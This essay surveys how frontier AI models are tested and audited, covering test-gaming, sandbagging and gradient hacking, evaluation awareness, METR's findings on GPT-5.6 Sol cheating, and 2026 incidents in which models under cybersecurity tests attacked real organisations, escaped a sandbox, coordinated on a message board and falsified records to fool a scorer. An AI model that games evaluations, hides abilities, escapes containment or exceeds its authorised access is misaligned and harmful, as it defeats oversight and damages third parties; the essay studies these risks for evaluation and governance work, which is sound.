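In July 2023 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, asked what a tester has to assume about a model before trusting each kind of evaluation.

| Kind of evaluation | What it can measure | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model tasks as it is | Ability or inclination | The model isn't gaming the test |
| Train it by rewarding success on the task, then test it | Ability | The model doesn't avoid succeeding during training |
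| Train it on examples drawn from the same set as the test questions, then test it | Ability | The model can't control how training changes it |
| Examine how well the developer understands the model | Inclination | Unknown |

Hubinger thought the plain test in the first row would become untrustworthy for advanced models, because nothing penalises a model for choosing whatever answer will mislead the tester. He also thought models would be better at recognising tests than testers would be at disguising them, since some facts are easy to check and very hard to fake. Paul Christiano's example is the factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody can work them out, so no tester can show them to a model, but a model could check them with one multiplication. A model that misbehaved only after seeing the factors would pass every test that anyone can build today.

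That much caution has a drawback for the model, which would also behave well throughout ordinary use and would be dangerous only if the factors turned up. A model that accepted weaker evidence would have more chances to misbehave, but testers would have more chances to catch it.

Training by reward, in the second row, is useful when testers can recognise success but can't demonstrate it. It fails if the model never succeeds during training, and a model could hide an ability by deliberately failing every time. Hubinger called this exploration hacking. Testers can counter it by adding human demonstrations, but then they need people who can do at least a weak form of the task.

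Testers can avoid that problem by preparing all the examples in advance, as in the third row, such as a set of questions about biological weapons. To hide its knowledge, the model would then have to predict how training was about to change it and steer the result, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger expected this to be too hard for any model that wasn't well beyond human ability, unless it could edit its own weights or keep records of its commitments.

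The two training methods work for testing ability because a model that pretends to know no chemistry gives wrong answers, and training changes it until the answers improve. But a model that pretends to be harmless already gives the answers its trainers want, so training doesn't remove the pretence. Testers also have no answer key for what a model would do if it had real power.

In 2023, Hubinger did not think good tests of inclination were urgent, because models were mostly too weak to cause a catastrophe. He thought developers could rely on tests of ability until a coming model might be dangerous, but should then also have to be confident about its inclinations. METR reasoned similarly in June 2026, when it concentrated on the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it considered them the more important limit on the danger from current models.

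### Testing the developer's understanding

Earlier in 2023, Hubinger had proposed examining how well developers understand what sort of model they have made and why training produced it. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and ordinary tests would continue alongside it. He feared that governments and companies would settle on behavioural tests by outside auditors. If models that passed those tests were considered safe, developers would have little reason to work on preventing deception.

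The obstacle, as he acknowledged, was that nobody knew how a developer could prove that it understood a model. One existing method checked whether a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour left out anything important. But an explanation in which every part of the model mattered to every behaviour would pass this check without explaining anything.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, have since found signs in the internal activity of six open-weight models that distinguished tests from other exchanges. They also found that what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes about being tested, so reading its output is not enough to learn whether it has recognised a test. But these models were much smaller than the frontier ones, and detecting one such signal falls far short of understanding a model well enough to vouch for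 its intentions.

### Carlsmith's hypothesis

Later that July, Carlsmith (2023) considered a more hopeful possibility in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a model to do any task it is capable of, provided that they can check whether it has done the task and the model isn't wildly superhuman.

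His example, borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, is a computer that the testers don't know how to hack. Its screen can show a blue banana only if somebody has hacked it. The model could hack the computer but very much wants not to. If the hypothesis is true, training will probably get the model to hack it anyway.

The argument in favour is that the knowledge is already in the model and training only has to bring it out. Shulman contrasted the model with a communist spy on the Manhattan Project. The spy could choose how much to help, and nobody adjusted his brain whenever he happened to do useful work, whereas training does adjust the model.

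Hubinger's objection concerns exploration. If the testers can't hack the computer themselves and the model shows them only failed attempts, they have nothing to reward. Carlsmith therefore set out a weaker version of the claim, limited to tasks that people can already do and therefore demonstrate. It covers much of what evaluators test, including many of the steps in autonomous replication.

A model hiding an ability also has to guess which tasks people can demonstrate. If it fails a task they can demonstrate, they may train it on the right answer, which could change the motives it was protecting. That risk might deter it from sandbagging even on tasks nobody can demonstrate. Carlsmith pointed out that this safeguard would depend on the model's uncertainty rather than the power of training, so it could weaken if models learned what their testers knew.

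He was unsure whether the hypothesis was true and wanted people to investigate it. Even if a version of it were true, testers couldn't necessarily identify the rare exceptions beforehand. If a model had 40 dangerous abilities and training had an independent 2% chance of failing to bring out each one, the chance that at least one stayed hidden would be about 55%. The benefits would still be large, since people could use even a hostile model to find security flaws, or evidence of its own bad intentions, whenever they could check the answer.

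Sandbagging also matters less when the danger is misuse, because testers then need only match what criminals could get out of the model.

### How well models recognise tests

These arguments were largely hypothetical in 2023. Since then, researchers have measured whether models can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked, for example, whether each exchange met a real need or existed to assess a model.

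A model guessing at random would rate a test as more test-like than a real exchange half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 76% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

The figures depend partly on which models wrote the transcripts. In one experiment, all the models rated exchanges written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. The real exchanges came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. Li and colleagues took their method to give an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

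Even 89% would not be enough for a model to fake good behaviour reliably. If the ratings follow the usual bell curves, a model that misbehaved whenever an exchange looked more like real use than a test would do so in about 19% of tests. To be caught in only one test in a thousand, it would have to behave well in about 91% of real exchanges. Hubinger's argument involves this trade-off, in which a cautious model gives up chances to misbehave in real use. Models give up fewer of these chances as they get better at recognising tests.

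Models also mention tests without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests of scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These are minimum figures for how often the models recognised tests, since a model may recognise one without writing it down.

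A model could notice a test and behave no differently, so the effect on its behaviour matters more than whether it notices. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models reasoned about what a test would reward, and reported that models often act more aligned when they think they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, concluded that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Other researchers, cited by Li and colleagues, altered the internal signals associated with this awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed, which is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour.

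Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI described how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test, wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, and therefore follow a dangerous instruction.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Exploiting the scoring has distorted test results more visibly than strategic good behaviour has. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

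| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

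METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may be right, but the time horizon contributed little to it. METR also thought the wording of its instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so another team might get a different cheating rate from the same model.

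A model's attempt to cheat is a nuisance when testers are measuring how long a software project it can complete, but it may be the most informative thing the model does when they are testing whether it can find and exploit software faults.

### When the test does the harm

Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that work on evaluations could cause unintended harm. A test of hacking ability is an obvious case, because the model has to attack something, often with its safeguards off. In 2026 two companies reported that models under test had reached the systems of real organisations.

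OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environments.

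The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real but continued, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if carried out on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026. It then released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic thought it had already gone too far.

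Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This conclusion fits the model that stopped better than it fits Opus 4.7, and it was convenient for the company, which was still discussing an independent review with METR.

Here the models mistook reality for a test and behaved worse, whereas the worry in 2023 was that a model would behave well because it had correctly recognised a test. Making tests more realistic is the natural way to stop models recognising them, but it could also make models more likely to mistake reality for a test. Anthropic pointed out that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details, so a model cannot tell from a convincing target that it has left the exercise.

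In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared information on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and OpenAI set the dates they could cover.

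METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents had already cheated to get the expected answer, but believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

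OpenAI later found that the software and instructions surrounding its public products could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, although it measured the improvement in another test. Customers would therefore probably see far better behaviour than the test had produced. OpenAI had also not been running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning, which it believed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

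### Whether any model was hiding its aims

The evidence since 2023 partly supports this worry. Models can often tell when they are being tested, sometimes change their behaviour because of it, and can exploit the scoring so heavily that a result can't be interpreted. The evidence does not show that any model has hidden a lasting harmful aim by behaving well until release.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to deceive the scorer. Some worked on falsifying records of what they had done, and METR found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also misbehaved during the test, when a model strategically pretending to behave well would be most careful. It looks much more like they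 were trying to pass by any means.

Failing to find a model that strategically fakes good behavior is weak evidence that none exists, since a successful one would leave the same record as an honest model. METR argued indirectly that any more serious tendencies in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have come to light, because the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt and OpenAI had detected them and told METR. This argument is reasonable for a model that hides things badly, but it is less reassuring about a model that is good at concealment.

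METR accepted that its argument could fail for later models. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. It thought the usual pre-release tests could not settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so.

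## Who wrote, ran and judged the tests

If outsiders need deep access to a developer's systems, as METR concluded, it matters how independent of the developer they are. An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. A company that designs the test may leave out the danger it would least like to find, and a company that runs the test may try less hard than an attacker would. If the company pays the evaluator, the evaluator may soften a finding to keep the contract. If the company alone decides what to do next, even a sound warning may change nothing. All this can happen without dishonesty, because people who believe their model is safe have little reason to keep looking after a clean result.

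### ARC and GPT-4

ARC tested GPT-4 with its own tasks and staff, and money does not seem to have compromised its independence. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, ARC's evaluation team, now called METR, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

OpenAI chose which versions ARC saw and alone decided whether to release GPT-4. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. It wrote that reliably judging the launch model's risky abilities would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI launched the model without this testing. The missing access mattered because the launch version later outperformed the early one in ARC's own pilot.

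METR later said it had not claimed to audit anything. ARC had been trying out methods with a cooperative company and had no power over the release.

### Campos's case against responsible scaling policies

In October 2023 Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards and studied safety rules in other dangerous industries, argued that responsible scaling policies left too much in the companies' hands. His argument runs roughly as follows:

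1. Managing a risk means showing that it is below a level stated in advance, in terms of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
2. A company that puts other people at risk should be answerable to them for that level.
3. A responsible scaling policy names abilities that will trigger more protection, but no acceptable level of risk, and the company chooses the abilities.
4. The company has no systematic method for finding dangers it has not thought of.
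5. The policy is voluntary, and the company can loosen it.
6. Therefore a company can keep every promise in its policy and still impose a risk that the public would reject, while the word "responsible" reassures people.

Campos modeled the first step on nuclear power. American regulators require reactors to be designed so that serious core damage should happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had given no comparable figure, and he complained that it dismissed the danger of misaligned models as "speculative" with little justification.

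The earlier example of a hundred models shows why a stated risk tolerance matters. Ninety models passed the test, and each still had about an 11% chance of being dangerous. A company with only a capability threshold could release all ninety, but one that had promised to accept no more than a 1% chance could release none.

Nobody can calculate such chances for AI with much confidence. Campos replied that nuclear engineers had begun estimating the risk of accidents when they understood them poorly. He suggested that a panel of risk managers, AI experts and forecasters estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that a particular state would steal a level 3 model and the chance that someone would then use it to make a biological weapon. The panel would publish its methods and results. Its estimates might well have been off by a factor of a hundred, but publishing them would still have shown people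 what risk they were being asked to accept, which a list of capability thresholds does not show.

Campos also objected to an exception in Anthropic's policy that let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor pushing the world towards catastrophe. He thought the exception undid the commitments. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", admit they could not show that the policies were sufficient, and say what the law should require.

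### A first step towards regulation

Defenders of these policies accepted much of this criticism. METR called the policies a first step. Paul Christiano wrote that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, that companies were unlikely to adopt them universally, and that the public should demand more safety than developers would offer. He estimated that a very good policy might reduce the risk tenfold, but agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call a 1% risk of extinction "responsible". He also thought changes to Anthropic's policy needed independent oversight, since the company's board could approve them on its own.

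He argued that the policies create urgency about protective measures and make effective regulation more likely by giving governments existing practices to build on. He added that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made regulation harder. His disagreement with Campos therefore depended largely on a prediction about how the policies would affect regulation, which arguments about testing could not settle.

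Evan Hubinger, who by then worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy, compared the policies with the pause in AI development that many campaigners wanted. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition for ending it, and that a company can write that condition into its policy. He expected governments to turn such commitments into law, because compelling the last few companies is easier once most have agreed. One reply was that a company deciding for itself when a pause can end faces the same competitive pressure that made it hurry.

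That pressure affected Anthropic's policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that a new version had dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close, so the new condition removes the pledge when it would have been hardest to keep. One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But no outsider could have prevented the change, which supports Campos's fifth step.

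Companies have sometimes slowed training without a binding pledge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after models misbehaved in 2026. The companies chose when to slow down and when to resume.

### What outsiders were allowed to see

In early 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that outsiders cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only send it requests and read its answers. Auditors with access to the weights and the model's internal activity can attack the model more effectively, fine-tune it, and study how it reaches its answers. The developer's code, training records and internal test results also help them work out where to look for problems. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems is much weaker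 evidence of safety if the auditor used only the public interface. Their objection matters less when a test does find a danger, since a tester who gets a model to help with an attack through an ordinary chat window doesn't need to see the weights.

Companies have serious reasons for limiting access. Someone might steal the weights, and criminals could use the best methods for drawing out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations described a fear that evaluators would take secrets to rival companies. Casper and colleagues suggested physical, technical and legal safeguards. For example, a developer can make theft harder by having auditors work on its machines in its own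 offices. The developer and the auditor may still disagree about what the auditor can publish, because the facts a company most wants to keep secret may be the ones that show how risky its model is.

Outside testers got better access after GPT-4. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes among them, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors of its model o3 received early versions and the final candidates for launch, whereas ARC had not received a final candidate for GPT-4. Government institutes depend on the companies for access to the models, though not for money.

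METR still had little time for testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for o1, and that METR thought more work on elicitation would probably have raised the scores. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. Short testing periods can favour the developer, since it can release a model sooner if the score is low.

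In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without some of its restrictions, and the model's private reasoning. METR's list of what it received did not include fine-tuning. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change any conclusion at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

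Earlier in 2026, METR had also tried examining companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. Such a review can cover a model that a company uses internally long before releasing it. METR again needed the companies' approval to publish non-public information.

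### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had little time to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three investigators first had two days on site, and that later invitations brought the total to six days. Each of them would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to cover all 1,300 or so, so it is not surprising that they left much of the reading to AI agents.

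The investigators still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so a short investigation on a company's terms can be valuable. The limits on their time and on the dates they could examine matter less for those findings than for conclusions drawn from what they did not find.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators working inside the company. They would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them with the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

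Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with banks, arguing that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Social ties are harder to avoid, because the field is small and the people best able to test frontier models tend to know the people who build them.

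More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's promise. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. They also said that a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.

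On the same day, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. The arrangement therefore seems to break the letter's rule against other significant business. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but its consultants would still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

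The main dispute was over publication. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company on much better terms. Six METR employees had company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Anthropic could not veto their findings.

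OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. The table compares two of these agreements with two at Anthropic, using the terms given by Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

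| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic may make narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
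| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to the agreed subjects | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo may explain how they limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a few models and selected tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI, and OpenAI may ask for other redactions |

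Transluce said its access was not "employee-like". OpenAI covers its computing costs but does not otherwise pay it, and must approve each member of its team. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refuses. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the staff under examination will read them. Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal models, which is a serious limit because an unreleased model may be the company's most capable and least examined.

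Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thought OpenAI had chosen good partners for useful work but had not kept Altman's promise. He considered Goodfire's role closer to contract work because it would be writing mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

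Conversations with staff matter because employees know about problems that nobody has written down. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In October OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be less willing to talk to evaluators.

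### What happened to METR's warning

By the end of November, embedded evaluation had led to more agreements than reports. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came from earlier arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but had not redacted anything. This is somewhat reassuring about this review but is little evidence about the system, because the public would probably never learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

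The other review was more critical. METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models were low as of 15 July. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. METR also estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier.

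Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was describing. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial one, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed.

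METR could tell the public that a threshold might have been crossed, which is much more than ARC could do in 2023, when OpenAI controlled both the evidence and the decision. But METR's finding did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, so Anthropic would again judge its own position. The last of the four kinds of independence was still almost entirely absent.

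Even an evaluator with full access and the power to block releases would have to rely on judgement, and could block a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Cotra argued that talk of "auditing" was premature because companies did not make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and nobody had a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

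## Audit-washing and what makes an audit count

Cotra's complaint that AI companies make no claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute would have been familiar to people who study software that ranks job applicants or predicts reoffending. By 2022 they had watched audits of such software become a business before anyone had agreed what an audit was. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (November 2022), by law professor Ellen Goodman and think-tank researcher Julia Tréhu, warned of audit-washing, the use of a weak or ill-defined audit to claim credit for accountability that does not exist. The term follows "greenwashing", in which a company earns an environmental reputation through cosmetic steps.

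One of Goodman and Tréhu's examples is Google. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period covered, and some of those cases suggested that it had broken wiretapping law. Such an assessment checks whether a company meets its own goals, whereas what Goodman and Tréhu call an audit uses a standard set by somebody else.

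### Honest audits that miss something

Audit-washing happens when somebody claims more than the auditor examined. Suppose an auditor tests whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, finds that it does, and reports exactly that. If the tool turns out to discriminate by age, the audit has missed a fault but misled nobody. If the vendor advertises the tool as "independently audited and free of bias", that is audit-washing, even if the auditor was honest and the vendor sincerely believes the advertisement.

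HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, did something close to this. It marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the auditors had reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and had not independently evaluated its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

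ARC's test of GPT-4 was not audit-washing, because OpenAI published the test's main limits, though the test may well have missed some of the model's abilities. Anyone who cited it as proof that the launched model was safe would have been audit-washing on OpenAI's behalf.

### How auditing became an industry

Outsiders whom no company had hired did much of the early work. The news organisation ProPublica showed that a scoring system for criminal defendants wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white ones. In 2018 a study called Gender Shades examined how well commercial facial analysis worked for different groups. The American government's standards agency had been testing facial recognition regularly without comparing groups, according to Raji and colleagues. When it did compare them, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify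 Asian and African American people than white men.

Companies then set up their own audit teams, and consultancies such as KPMG and Deloitte began to market services in the field. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) studied what people in the field were doing. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work, interviewed 10 leading figures, and received 152 replies to a survey, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit.

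Only 7% of the auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. The researchers asked 43 of them to share documents about their audits, and four provided a link to results. Some blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that nobody made. Of 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 wanted the audited company to commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 23 wanted the power to require changes before release.

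These numbers are small, and most replies came from the United States. Companies may also have had good reasons to reject particular recommendations. But the auditors had little reason to exaggerate how often clients ignored them, since that does little to promote their services. Several people told the researchers that company lawyers preferred not to look for bias at all, because a company that finds a problem may be liable for it.

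### Four questions for the tests of 2023

Goodman and Tréhu wanted every audit requirement to specify who audits, what they examine, why, and how. The "why" included the consequences of falling short, and the "how" included the standard. By these conditions, the 2023 tests of frontier models were far from being audits.

| Question | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Anthropic's policy (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|
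| Who examines the model? | OpenAI, experts it invited, and ARC | Mainly Anthropic |
| What do they examine? | An early version and, in part, the launch version | Each model at set intervals during training |
| Against which standard? | No published pass mark | Thresholds that Anthropic wrote |
| What follows from a bad result? | OpenAI decides | Anthropic promises to pause, but may revise the test with its board's approval |

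Anthropic's policy answered all four questions, which was an advance. But because the company chose the thresholds, checking a model against them was an assessment in Goodman and Tréhu's sense, like the one that Google passed. An outside evaluator could have usefully confirmed that Anthropic had followed its policy, though this would not have shown whether the thresholds were set at the right level.

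The lack of a standard to audit against may matter more than the lack of an outside auditor. Goodman and Tréhu discussed a bill in Washington, DC, that would have made businesses audit their own software for discrimination and report to the attorney general. They thought self-auditing might be enough in that case, because the law already defines wrongful discrimination. But no law defined how much help a model may give with a biological weapon.

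A general-purpose model is also harder to audit than a hiring tool because nobody can list everything it might do. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first firms to audit algorithms, refused to audit Facebook because its harms were too widespread and varied for any simple template. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, an October 2023 report from the research institute Data & Society, argued that companies should use red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, alongside other forms of accountability. A red team can show that a model has a fault, but if it finds none, it can't conclude whether the model passes without a standard to judge it against.

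Facebook's civil rights audit lacked only consequences. Under pressure from Congress and campaigners, the company commissioned the audit in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer. Their final report, in 2020, was scathing. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all, and nobody could make it do so. The campaigner Rashad Robinson called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". Murphy and Cacace were independent enough to criticise their client in public, as METR later was when it questioned whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

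### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Raji and colleagues reviewed evidence from finance, environmental protection, health and other fields on how far money affects an auditor's findings. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose where to have their cars' emissions tested tend to choose lenient stations. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

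Working with a company for years can make an auditor less independent, but it also helps the auditor understand the company better. Anthropic's complaint that it could have helped ARC find more is an example of the same tradeoff. Financial regulators compromise by requiring audit firms to change the lead partner on an audit periodically, and the evidence on whether this works is mixed.

Raji and colleagues concluded that an audit may be no different in practice from one the company does itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and doesn't have to do much about the result. ARC took no payment for testing GPT-4, but the other conditions applied. Anthropic's paid agreement with Accenture in 2026 meets more of these conditions than ARC's testing did.

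### The argument for moving beyond audits

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued that better audits would not be enough. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has agreed which harms an AI audit should look for, or how.
2. The company or its auditor can therefore choose the harms least threatening to the company.
3. Audits examine procedures and technical performance, so a large company can treat them as a cost of doing business.
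4. Politicians who have required an audit feel less need for firm limits on what companies may do.
5. Therefore a policy built around audits may protect the industry from stricter rules.

The institute pointed out that the industry favoured voluntary frameworks. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce had told Congress in 2022 that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation". The fourth step is the weakest because this testimony shows what companies preferred, but not that lawmakers would have passed stricter rules if nobody had proposed audits.

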